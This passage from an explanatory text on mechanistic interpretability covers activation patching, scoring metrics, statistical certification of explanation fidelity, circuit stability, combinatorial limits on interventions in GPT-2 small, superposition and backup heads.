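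The choice between averages and values from another input can matter as much. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) used an automatic search to find circuits in a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 that was completing date ranges with a later year than the one in the prompt. The search returned 28 connections when activations were replaced with averages, and 16 of those 28 when they were replaced with values from another prompt. When the averages were taken separately at each position, it returned 33 connections, only 14 of which were among the 28. This last circuit's answer differed from the full network's on 41% of inputs, compared with about 20% for the other two circuits.

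### Which prompts, which positions, how strong

The changed prompt determines what information a patch can carry. In the running example, both prompts contain a repeated name, so a patch can show which components carry that name's identity or position, but not which ones detect that a name is repeated. To find those, the researcher could replace the second "John" with "Anna", so that no name is repeated.

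Most patching also needs prompts with the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models handle damaged inputs, covers four kinds of damage: deleted words, added distracting text, replaced words and misspellings. Its patching experiments cover only replaced words and misspellings, and leave out any prompt whose two versions differ in token count, so they can't show how the models recover from missing or extra words.

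Patching a component at the wrong position may have no effect even if the component is essential. The duplicate token heads write their signal at the second "John", so patching their output only at the last position should have little direct effect. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* follows information through the network by restoring, at every fifth layer, either the positions where the two prompts differ or all the others. If restoring the differing positions helps in early layers but restoring the others helps more in later ones, the information has moved to the other positions between those layers.

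An intervention's strength matters most for steering and noise, where the researcher chooses it freely. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, point out that a steering vector's multiplier can't be compared between methods, since 2 may be weak for one and extreme for another. They measure how far the activation moves from its original value instead, scaled to make methods comparable. Méloux and colleagues varied the noise amplitude from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found that the components identified as important changed with it. The overlap between circuits was most erratic at around 0.2. They recommend testing a range of strengths, because a result at a single strength may hold only near that strength.

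### How to score the output

The logit difference changes whenever an intervention shifts one name's logit relative to the other's. It does not detect a component that raises both logits equally, for example by making names in general more likely as the next word.

Measuring the probability of the right name would detect that component, but it distorts the size of effects. Suppose the right name has a probability of 1% on the changed prompt. A patch that raises the name's logit by 1 increases its probability to about 2.7%, while one that lowers the logit by 1 reduces it to about 0.4%. The helpful patch appears to have almost three times the effect of the harmful one, although both change the logit by the same amount. This makes harmful components easy to overlook. With token replacement, Zhang and Nanda detected both negative name movers using the logit difference, but only one using probability.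 This is one reason they recommend the logit difference.

A third score, KL divergence, measures how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens have moved from those on the original prompt. It detects changes in the probabilities of tokens other than the two names, but it doesn't show which answer became more likely.

Researchers often convert the effect of a patch into a share of the gap between the two prompts:

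recovery = (patched score − changed-prompt score) / (original score − changed-prompt score)

If the original prompt scores 3, the changed prompt −3 and the patched run 1.5, recovery is 75%. Barez and colleagues warn that this ratio becomes unstable when the two prompts score about the same. With scores of 0.4 and 0.3, a patched score of 0.6 gives a recovery of 300%. Tests of whole circuits have the same problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) examined circuits that did well on average but terribly on some prompts, and traced most of the terrible scores to this ratio. The circuits' scores tended to be worst where the full network's scores on the two prompts were close.

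A common remedy is to set values below 0% to 0% and values above 100% to 100%, but this changes what the average means. For example, recoveries of 150% and 50% average 100% before this change and 75% after it.

### Activations that the network never produces

When we test an explanation by intervening on activations, we assume the altered network still works in its usual way, but the intervention can produce a combination of activations that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. One input lies at the far right of the disc and another at the top. Patching the vertical value from the second input into the first input's activations gives a point about 1.41r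 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that patching single coordinates will eventually produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

They also checked three methods in trained networks: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with a reconstruction from learned features, and swapping values in a learned subspace. In each case the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. The conclusions of such experiments can still be right. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix that turns the unnatural part into zero, that part can't affect anything later.

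An unnatural activation is a more serious problem when it triggers a mechanism that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has four numerical inputs, a, b, c and d, and three neurons. Each neuron outputs the value below if that value is positive, and 0 otherwise.

- Neuron 1: 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- Neuron 2: b − 0.5
- Neuron 3: a + b − c − d

The network adds up the three outputs and assigns the input to class A if the total is above 0, and to class B otherwise. Each class has only two natural activations. To turn B into A, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

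| Activation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network classifies both altered activations as class A, but the first one only because of neuron 3, which is never active on a natural input. Someone who looked only at the output might mistakenly think they had found how the network recognises class A.

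Grant and colleagues suggest moving an altered activation to the nearest mixture of real class-A activations and checking whether the effect remains. In this example the effect disappears, which they take as confirmation that it was an artefact. The test doesn't justify that conclusion here, because the nearest mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), never occurs naturally either. It is the average of the two class-A activations and gives a total of 0, so the network would assign the average class-A activation to class B. The example also shows a danger of using averages as replacement values.

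An unnatural activation can also have harmful effects that a test misses. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value. After the first alteration above, the network answers A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. Without the alteration, no context value below 1 would make it answer C. If a researcher tested only values below 0.75, the intervention would seem to work as intended.

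Several checks can reveal such problems:

- Compare the distance between altered and natural activations with the distance between two sets of natural ones.
- Look for neurons that become active after the intervention but never on natural inputs of the intended kind.
- Repeat the intervention in several contexts.

When researchers swap activations in a learned subspace, they can also add a penalty that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones with the intended values. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on this penalty alone cut the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99%. The subspace also transferred better to classes outside its training set. But Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell which departures from natural activations are harmful. A smaller departure makes a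 hidden mechanism less likely but doesn't rule one out, and checking every context is infeasible.

### Controls

The modular addition test compared the key frequencies with random ones. For components, Barez and colleagues likewise recommend repeating necessity and sufficiency tests on random sets of the same size, and including random directions among the baselines. Steering experiments usually compare the steering vector with a random vector of equal length. If the random vector also changes the behaviour, the steering vector's effect may come from its length and not from what it represents.

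Testing the intervention on unrelated tasks shows whether its effect is specific to the target behaviour. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the absolute effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the absolute effects on the target and all the control behaviours. An effect of 2 on the target and 0.5 on each of two controls gives 2/3. This ratio depends heavily on the number of controls and on whether their scores use comparable scales, so the individual effects are worth reporting too.

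When the network writes free text, the text also has to remain readable. A model that just repeats "coffee coffee coffee" mentions coffee but doesn't discuss it coherently. Bhalla and colleagues call the conflict between changing the text as intended and keeping it coherent the coherence-intervention trade-off. They tried to make four language models mention one of ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess or snow, in response to 210 open-ended prompts. For each method, they recorded how often the topic appeared and had another language model rate the text's coherence. They compared these ratings with those of human raters. They also measured perplexity, which is high when a strong language model assigns the text a low probability.

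Interventions on internal features often damaged the text, and prompting the model worked better. Bhalla and colleagues chose prompts that leave room for almost any topic, so they regard their results as a kind of upper bound for these methods. Tests of explanations should compare interventions at equal coherence, because a feature that produces its topic only when the text becomes incoherent is weak evidence for its label.

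### How many runs

A fidelity of 0.92 from 50 runs and the same figure from 5,000 support different claims. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the evaluation of an explanation as a problem in statistics and begins by defining what the researcher is trying to estimate:

θ = the average of Y(x, i), for x drawn from D and i drawn from Π

Here x is an input, i is an intervention, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For example, Y can be 1 if the network and the explanation disagree and 0 if they agree, in which case fidelity is 1 − θ. D is the distribution of inputs and Π is the distribution of interventions. The researcher has to declare both, because θ depends on both. For example, the same explanation can have high fidelity under mild interventions and low fidelity under severe ones.

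If the researcher draws n input-intervention pairs independently, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample average misses θ by more than ε:

P(|sample average − θ| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To keep this chance at or below δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

2nε² = log(2/δ), so n = log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05. The logarithm of 40 is 3.689, and dividing by 0.005 gives 737.8, so 738 runs are enough.

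| Margin ε | Confidence 1 − δ | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 738 |
| 0.05 | 99% | 1,060 |
| 0.025 | 95% | 2,952 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 18,445 |

The number of runs needed grows slowly as the confidence level rises and quickly as the margin of error narrows. The formula doesn't include the size of the network or the number of possible interventions, so 738 runs estimate an average equally well for a small network and a huge one. But they estimate only the average and can easily miss a rare failure. The runs also have to be independent. Reusing the same 50 prompts with different patches doesn't count as 738 independent draws from all prompts.

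### Stopping early

The formula assumes that the researcher fixes n in advance, and the 5% error rate applies to a single look at the results. In practice, people often check after every hundred runs and stop once the results look good enough. This raises the error rate, because someone who stops at the first good result is more likely to stop during a lucky streak. If the checking continued indefinitely, the ordinary interval would eventually exclude the true value, even if the experimenter were honest.

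A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one computed after each run, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. The simplest way to build one is to divide the permitted probability of error, δ, among all possible sample sizes. Asiaee assigns δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) to the interval after run n. These amounts add up to δ because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. The researcher then uses δₙ in place of δ in Hoeffding's formula and may stop at any time.

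This protection is costly. After 738 runs the margin is about 0.109 instead of 0.05, and reaching 0.05 takes 4,172 runs.

Asiaee's second method needs far fewer runs when the scores vary little. It works as if, for each possible value of θ, a gambler started with 1 unit of money and bet against that value. If θ has that value, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. So the researcher can rule out a value once the gambler betting against it reaches 20 units, no matter how often the results have been checked.

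For example, suppose the network and the explanation agree on every run, and the gambler bets against a disagreement rate of 10%. With the largest bet Asiaee allows, each agreement multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05. Because 1.05⁶² is just over 20, about 62 agreements in a row are enough to rule out a disagreement rate of 10%. When Asiaee compared a network with an exact copy of itself, the betting method took 64 runs to certify a fidelity of 0.90, slightly more than 62 because the gambler starts with smaller bets. The Hoeffding sequence took 889 runs.

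### Looking for failures, and testing many components

When an explanation fails on some interventions, a researcher may naturally try more like them. A plain average over the new sample would make the explanation look worse than it is under Π. Importance weights correct for this by multiplying each score by the intervention's probability under Π, divided by the probability with which the researcher drew it.

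Suppose that one suspicious kind of swap makes up 10% of Π, and that the explanation fails on all of those swaps and no others, so the true failure rate is 10%. The researcher takes 70% of the draws from Π and the other 30% from the suspicious swaps alone. Suspicious swaps then make up 37% of the sample, so the unweighted failure rate is 37%. Weighting each failure by 0.10/0.37, or about 0.27, brings the estimate back to 10%. Keeping a fixed share of draws from Π also limits the weights, here to 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so a few runs can't dominate the estimate.

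Testing many components makes it more likely that some results are wrong by chance. With a separate 95% interval for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, about seven intervals could miss the true value, and the largest measured effect is probably partly due to luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 144 heads and a margin of 0.05, this raises the sample size required by Hoeffding's bound from 738 to 1,732 runs per head. Asiaee says researchers who don't correct for selection should state that their intervals are optimistic.

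### What Asiaee could certify

The first experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Asiaee built smaller versions of it by reducing its second hidden layer from 512 units to 256 or fewer, and treated each smaller version as an explanation of the original. Asiaee tested each one with interchange interventions, in which each remaining unit had a fixed probability of receiving its value from another image, and checked whether the smaller network and the original recognised the same digit. The table shows three ways of reducing the layer to 256 units.

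| Reduction method | Fidelity, half swapped | Fidelity, a tenth swapped | Runs to certify 0.90, betting | Runs to certify 0.90, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the units that vary least | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Merge units with fitted formulas | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 |
| Remove units at random | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 |

The numbers of runs are for the milder test, which swaps a tenth of the units on average. With half swapped, no reduced network reached a certified fidelity of 0.90. A researcher who reported only one test could call the first network an almost perfect explanation or reject it, depending on which test they chose.

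The control in the bottom row, which removes half the units at random, also passed the 0.90 threshold in the milder test, so a certificate at that level is weak evidence that someone chose the right units. To compare two explanations, Asiaee recommends running both on the same inputs and interventions and estimating the difference directly. In the harsher test, merging units beat random removal by an estimated 0.033. This exceeds the betting margin of 0.016, which supports a real difference, but falls within the Hoeffding margin of 0.067.

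The choice of score made little difference in mild tests. But in a separate comparison with half the units swapped, Asiaee measured a fidelity of 0.674 by counting disagreements and 0.578 with a KL score limited to values between 0 and 1. The two intervals didn't overlap.

The second experiment measured how much of the IOI behaviour in GPT-2 small is recovered by restoring particular heads' activations from the original prompt. Restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered 0.972 on average, with recovery clipped to between 0 and 1 on each prompt. The betting method certified a recovery of at least 0.90 after 102 runs and at least 0.95 after 357. The Hoeffding sequence needed 1,875 runs to certify 0.90 and had not certified 0.95 after 2,000. Restoring three name movers alone recovered 0.964. These heads act near the end of the mechanism, so restoring them can bring back the answer regardless of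 what happened earlier in it. The larger circuit's high recovery is therefore poor evidence about what its other ten heads do.

Adaptive sampling, which concentrates on likely failures, didn't make certification faster. Certifying the best reduced digit network took 131 runs with adaptive sampling and 64 when Asiaee drew directly from Π. Asiaee considers adaptive sampling more useful for finding failures, but the evidence is mixed. In one comparison, showing that a poor explanation had a fidelity below 0.70 took a median of 88 runs with direct sampling from Π, 118 with a sampler that learned from earlier failures, and 201 with one that had a fixed focus on influential units. Each method had only five trials, and the learning sampler was faster than direct sampling in three and slower in two.

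Asiaee also repeated an evaluation 500 times in each of several settings, including one where the result was checked every ten runs and the evaluation stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The confidence sequences contained the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level requires. This guarantee applies only to the estimate of the score, so a certificate doesn't show whether the score captures the claim being tested.

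### How much circuits vary

An interval for a circuit's fidelity doesn't show whether another sample of prompts would have produced the same circuit. Méloux and colleagues measured this for a popular family of automatic methods that score each connection's importance on every prompt, average the scores, and keep the most important connections.

The scores already vary widely across prompts at the first step, measuring the effect of each connection. Méloux and colleagues computed these effects exactly in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its average. With a faster approximation that most researchers use, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

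They then ran the whole search on different data and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The figures below are averages over three models and the available tasks.

| Change to the data | Jaccard index | Disagreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts with repetition | 0.561 | 44% |
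| Generate new prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

For two circuits of 100 connections each, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72 connections, and an index of 0.790 means they share about 88. Resampling with repetition is the harshest of these tests, partly because each sample leaves out about a third of the prompts. Circuits were less stable in the two Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

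Changing the settings of the search could have an even larger effect. On the IOI task in the chat version of Llama, one variant of the method found a circuit whose index with the typical circuit across settings was only 0.071. These circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the network on at least 69% of inputs. This shows that the search was unreliable, but it is weaker evidence about whether the network has a stable mechanism to find.

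Wu and colleagues separate these two possibilities. With a more careful importance score, circuits from different samples overlapped as much as before or more, so part of the instability came from the measurement. But they also found circuits for individual prompts, and these grouped by template. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are", prompts from the same group of templates had similar circuits, while circuits from different groups shared almost no connections.

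This seems to conflict with the index of 0.799 for paraphrases. However, Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, which can hide differences between prompts, and they did no paraphrasing on the subject-verb task. If the network uses different connections for different templates, a larger sample will produce a more precise average over the templates that the researcher happened to include, rather than one circuit for the task.

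Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the prompts at least 100 times and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap index is above 0.8. The circuits in their own resampling test fell well short of that.

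## How many interventions a single layer allows

Even one layer of GPT-2 small allows far more interventions than anyone could run. Repeating an evaluation on new prompts shows how much its result depends on the prompts, but not what untried interventions would do.

### Why one layer is a natural target

Suppose a researcher pauses GPT-2 small after one of its layers and records the residual stream at every token position. The later layers receive no other input, so the earlier heads and neurons can affect the output only through these numbers. Mueller and colleagues therefore call a full layer a causal bottleneck. If the researcher replaces the whole stream with the one from another prompt, the network produces exactly the output it would have produced for that prompt.

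A complete map from the states of the stream at this point to the network's outputs would predict every effect of earlier computation on those outputs. Ablating an earlier head, patching an earlier neuron or changing a word in the prompt all produce some state at the bottleneck, and the map would give the output for that state. The map wouldn't explain how the earlier layers produce the state, and it wouldn't cover interventions in later layers.

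The bottleneck includes every position, because heads in later layers can still read from earlier positions. The prompt about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so its state after any layer has 14 × 768 = 10,752 numbers. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation gives a maximum of 1,024 positions, so the state can have at most 1,024 × 768 = 786,432 numbers.

Some newer designs complicate interventions at a single layer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examines, has four parallel residual streams, and a researcher would have to record all four. In Kimi K3, layers can also retrieve representations from earlier depths through what SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* calls attention residuals, so information from earlier layers may still reach later ones after a researcher replaces the state at one layer.

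### Counting heads and neurons

The simplest case is one prompt, with each component either ablated or left alone. A layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, so there are 2^12 = 4,096 subsets of heads to ablate, including the empty one. At 1,000 runs a second, testing them all takes about four seconds.

The same layer has 3,072 neurons, and MosaicML lists the same number for its version of the network. These neurons have 2^3072 possible subsets, or about 10^925 (3,072 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 924.8). Restricting the search to small sets helps only to a limited extent.

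| Neurons ablated together | Number of sets | Time at 1,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,072 | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 4.7 million | 79 minutes |
| 3 | 4.8 billion | 56 days |
| 4 | 3.7 trillion | 117 years |
| 5 | 2.3 quadrillion | 72,000 years |

A computer a thousand times faster would finish the sets of four in about six weeks, but would still need 72 years for the sets of five. Mueller and colleagues give this growth in the number of sets as one of two main reasons why researchers seldom study sets of neurons. The other is that concepts don't always correspond to neurons.

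These times also assume that the researcher ablates each neuron at every position at once, uses a single replacement value and studies a single prompt. For pairs of neurons, the other choices multiply the work as follows:

- Positions: with 14 positions there are 43,008 combinations of neuron and position, which form 925 million pairs. Testing them takes 11 days.
- Strengths: five possible strengths for each member of a pair give 25 combinations, which raises the time to 268 days.
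- Prompts: repeating everything on 100 prompts takes 73 years.

A hundred prompts is also a tiny sample. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^66 possible sequences of 14 tokens. Limiting an explanation to realistic inputs would exclude most of these as gibberish, but realistic inputs still vary in a great many ways. For example, almost any object could enter a photograph from any side. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, considers this limit and admits to having once favoured it.

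### Covering the directions

A researcher can also add a vector pointing in any direction to the residual stream. Because there are infinitely many directions, it is more useful to ask how many a researcher would have to test for every direction to lie close to a tested one. The area of a sphere gives a lower bound on that number.

1. Represent each direction by a vector of length 1, and call two directions close if the distance between their tips is at most 0.5. The squared distance is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Setting this to 0.25 gives cos θ = 0.875, or an angle of about 29°.
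2. Each tested direction therefore accounts for a spherical cap, the part of the unit sphere within 29° of it. The edge of the cap has a radius of √(1 − 0.875²) ≈ 0.484.
3. The cap is flatter than a hemisphere with the same edge, so it has a smaller area. In n dimensions, a sphere's surface area grows with the radius to the power n − 1. The hemisphere has ½ × 0.484^(n−1) times the area of the whole unit sphere, and the cap has less.
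4. N caps can cover the sphere only if their areas add up to at least the whole, so N must be greater than 2 × (1/0.484)^(n−1).

On a circle, seven directions are enough for every other direction to lie within 29° of one of them. On an ordinary sphere, the cap within 29° of a direction covers one sixteenth of the surface, so at least 16 directions are needed. The lower bound exceeds 1,300 in ten dimensions and 10^241 for n = 768. This last count is for a single position and a single strength, and 29° is a coarse resolution.

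Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of states is finite. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit as (1 + 2R/δ)^m, where m is the number of coordinates, each coordinate lies between −R and R, and δ is the smallest difference that counts. Even with ten distinguishable values per coordinate, 768 coordinates have 10^768 states.

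### More features than dimensions

Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, so a researcher can't ignore directions that don't line up with single neurons. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then recover the list. The networks stored more features than they had dimensions when they included a slight nonlinearity and the features were rarely active. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), these toy networks show that superposition occurs in at least some situations.

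*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the idea with five features in two dimensions, their directions spaced 72° apart like the points of a pentagon. When feature 1 is active alone, projecting the activation onto its direction gives 1. When feature 2 is active too, the same projection gives 1.31, and the extra 0.31 is interference. The network can tolerate this if few features are active at once.

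Suppose feature 1 points along the axis of neuron 1. The table shows the effect of setting neuron 1 to zero while a single feature is active. Without the ablation, every value in the last column would be 1.

| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Projection after ablating neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 | 0.35 |
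| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.90 |

The ablation removes feature 1 and weakens the other four by different amounts, so a change in behaviour could come from any of them. To change only feature 3, a researcher would have to alter both neurons in the ratio −0.81 to 0.59.

Interference can be worse than in the example with features 1 and 2. If features 1 and 3 are active together, their sum points exactly in the direction of feature 2. Projecting the sum onto feature 2 then gives 0.62, although feature 2 is inactive, while projecting it onto feature 1 or 3 gives only 0.19. The arrangement therefore works only if features 1 and 3 are rarely active together.

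A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 directions that are all perpendicular, but it has room for 300,000 directions that are all at least 75° apart. The cap argument shows that two random directions are less than 75° apart with a probability below 10^−11. Among 300,000 random directions there are 45 billion pairs, so on average fewer than one pair would be that close, and some arrangement must therefore have none. Shi and colleagues caution that separating every pair does not guarantee that a network can read back sums of features. If a single linear map has to recover every combination of k active features, the required width grows almost with the square of k.

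A neuron can respond to several things without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that this also happens when feature directions are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons. In both cases, single neurons are poor units for interventions, so the researcher has to search among directions.

### Current models

GPT-2 small is narrow by current standards. The table compares it with two recent open-weight models and gives the covering bound for each.

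| Model | Layers | Width of the stream | Directions needed to cover one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | More than 10^241 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 4,096 | More than 10^1,290 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 7,168 | More than 10^2,258 |

The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Flash treats its four streams as one, so it understates the problem.

The discrete counts also grow in larger models. According to Hugging Face's page on *Kimi K3*, the model has 96 attention heads, so one layer has about 8 × 10^28 subsets of heads. Testing them all, which took four seconds in GPT-2 small, becomes impossible. In almost every layer, the neurons are divided into 896 groups called experts, with 3,072 neurons each, or about 2.75 million in total. Testing all pairs of these neurons would take 120 years at 1,000 runs a second. But for any one token, the model uses only 16 of these experts, plus two that all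 tokens share, and testing all pairs within the 16 would take two weeks at the same speed. A thousand runs a second is optimistic for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

### Estimating an average or ruling out exceptions

A researcher can estimate an average from 738 runs with the same precision in a layer of any size. But showing that an explanation never fails requires considering every intervention, which becomes harder with each added neuron or dimension.

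Suppose that an explanation predicts the network correctly unless three particular neurons out of the 3,072 are ablated together. A researcher who ablates random sets of ten will include all three with probability

(10 × 9 × 8) / (3,072 × 3,071 × 3,070) ≈ 1 in 40 million.

After 738 runs, the researcher will almost certainly have seen no failures and will report a fidelity close to 100%. This is a correct estimate of the average, which is 99.9999975%.

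Larger sets include all three neurons more often. If the researcher ablates each neuron with probability one half, an average of one run in eight ablates all three, but each run also ablates about 1,535 other neurons.

| How the researcher chooses neurons | Runs per hit, on average | Other neurons ablated with them |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 at random | 4.8 billion | 0 |
| Exactly 10 at random | 40 million | 7 |
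| Each with probability 1% | 1 million | About 31 |
| Each with probability 10% | 1,000 | About 307 |
| Each with probability 50% | 8 | About 1,535 |

The last method would work very well if ablating the other neurons did no harm. The researcher could take a failing run, restore some of the neurons, check whether the failure remained, and repeat this to find the three within a few dozen runs. But in a real network, ablating half of a layer is likely to cause many other failures. Similarly, Asiaee's digit networks did much worse with half of their units swapped than with a tenth.

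A systematic search would do better than random draws, but not by enough. Each set of ten neurons contains 120 different triples, so covering every triple takes at least 40 million sets. This would take about 11 hours at 1,000 runs a second, but it tests only one prompt and one replacement value, and it would miss any failure that needs four neurons. The other seven neurons in a set might also hide a failure or cause a different one.

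The problem is similar for directions. The average effect of intervening along random directions in the residual stream is easy to estimate, but a random direction has less than a 1 in 10^241 chance of falling within 29° of a particular one. If a network uses a single direction for some concept, testing random directions is very unlikely to reveal the effect of intervening along that one.

Researchers who look for rare inputs rather than rare interventions face the same difficulty. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with harmful outputs with probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9, which are too rare to estimate by ordinary sampling. The three-neuron failure, at 2.5 × 10^−8, falls within this range. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found two approaches that beat ordinary sampling in small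 transformers. The better one searches for inputs that trigger the output, and the other extrapolates from the logits seen on ordinary inputs. However, according to the 2026 paper, searching over inputs often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs, so the estimate falls to zero.

That paper instead splits a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. This could work for ablations if removing one or two of the three neurons weakened the behaviour a little. If the behaviour doesn't change until all three are gone, there are no intermediate steps to follow.

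The three-neuron failure, though rare, refutes the claim that the explanation holds under every ablation in the layer. Nobody ablates neurons during ordinary use, so the failure may be harmless in practice unless some input can silence the same neurons.

### What would make the space smaller

The counts so far assume that each intervention could have any effect. The effects in a real network can't be that arbitrary, because about 125 million weights determine all 10^925 outcomes in GPT-2 small. Olah compares this to a computer program, whose code compactly describes its behaviour on an enormous number of inputs. A programmer can understand the program without trying every input, partly because its memory divides into variables that make sense separately. Olah argues that researchers need to divide a network's activations into similar pieces. Whether a network has such pieces is an empirical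 question, but several kinds of regularity would make a search easier.

Smoothness means that similar activations lead to similar outputs. The covering bound already assumes this, since otherwise we could infer nothing about nearby directions from testing one. Smoothness makes a finite number of tests sufficient, but that number can still be too large to run. Even if behaviour changed so slowly that one test could represent every direction within 60° of the one tested, covering all directions in a 768-dimensional space would take more than 10^48 tests.

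Sparsity would help much more. If only 20 known neurons affected a behaviour, they would have about a million subsets, which a researcher could test in 17 minutes. Some evidence suggests that networks use few dimensions for particular jobs. *Talking Heads* examines a mechanism in two language models that selectively inhibits items in the context, much as the S-inhibition heads do. The models write the relevant features into low-dimensional subspaces, which later layers read. One such subspace in GPT-2 has three dimensions, so a few dozen directions would cover it to within 29°. But the researcher must first find the subspace, and other behaviours may use other subspaces of the same layer.

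Assuming additivity would reduce the number of runs the most. If the effect of ablating several neurons were always the sum of their separate effects, one normal run and 3,072 single ablations would predict the result for all 10^925 subsets, and would take about three seconds. If pairs of neurons could also interact, but larger groups added no further interaction, 4.7 million runs would be enough. There is good evidence that effects in trained networks often aren't additive, as with the backup name movers. A researcher using either shortcut would also fail to predict the three-neuron failure, because ablating any one or two of the neurons would appear harmless, and the researcher would conclude that ablating all three is harmless too.

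## Why testing components one at a time is not enough

Effects can fail to add up even with only two components. Suppose a behaviour scores 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't, and depends on components A and B in one of three ways. In the first, each component contributes half the score. In the second (AND), the behaviour needs both components, and in the third (OR), either one is enough.

| Components ablated | Score, half each | Score, AND | Score, OR |
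|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint drop predicted by adding the single drops | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Ablating both components lowers the score by 1 in every column. The single effects add up to a drop of 2 for AND and 0 for OR. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects is an interaction effect.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses the same two gates to explain that noising and denoising fail in opposite cases. Noising either part of an AND breaks the behaviour, but noising only one part of an OR does nothing because the other part still has its original value. Denoising one part of an OR restores the behaviour, but denoising only one part of an AND does nothing because the other part is still wrong.

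### Backup heads

The best-known OR arrangement in a trained network is the name movers in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues noticed that each class in their circuit had several heads, so they ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed other heads that do the same job. The score fell by only 5%. When they repeated their path patching in the ablated network, other heads were now directly raising the logit of the right name. They called the eight with the largest direct effect backup name movers. In the intact network, four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mostly copy the subject.

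Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how far the effects of ablation are from additive. Ablating the three name movers changed a score of 2.57 by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

They also prove that measurements on single components in the intact network can be unable to reveal a backup. A small formula shows why:

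y = a + (1 − a)b

Suppose a and b are both normally 1, so the output y is 1. Ablating b or changing it slightly leaves y at 1, because the formula for y multiplies b by 1 − a, which is zero. Both tests give the same results for a third component that also has the value 1 but that the network never uses. They distinguish b from the unused component only after a researcher sets a to zero, because y then equals b.

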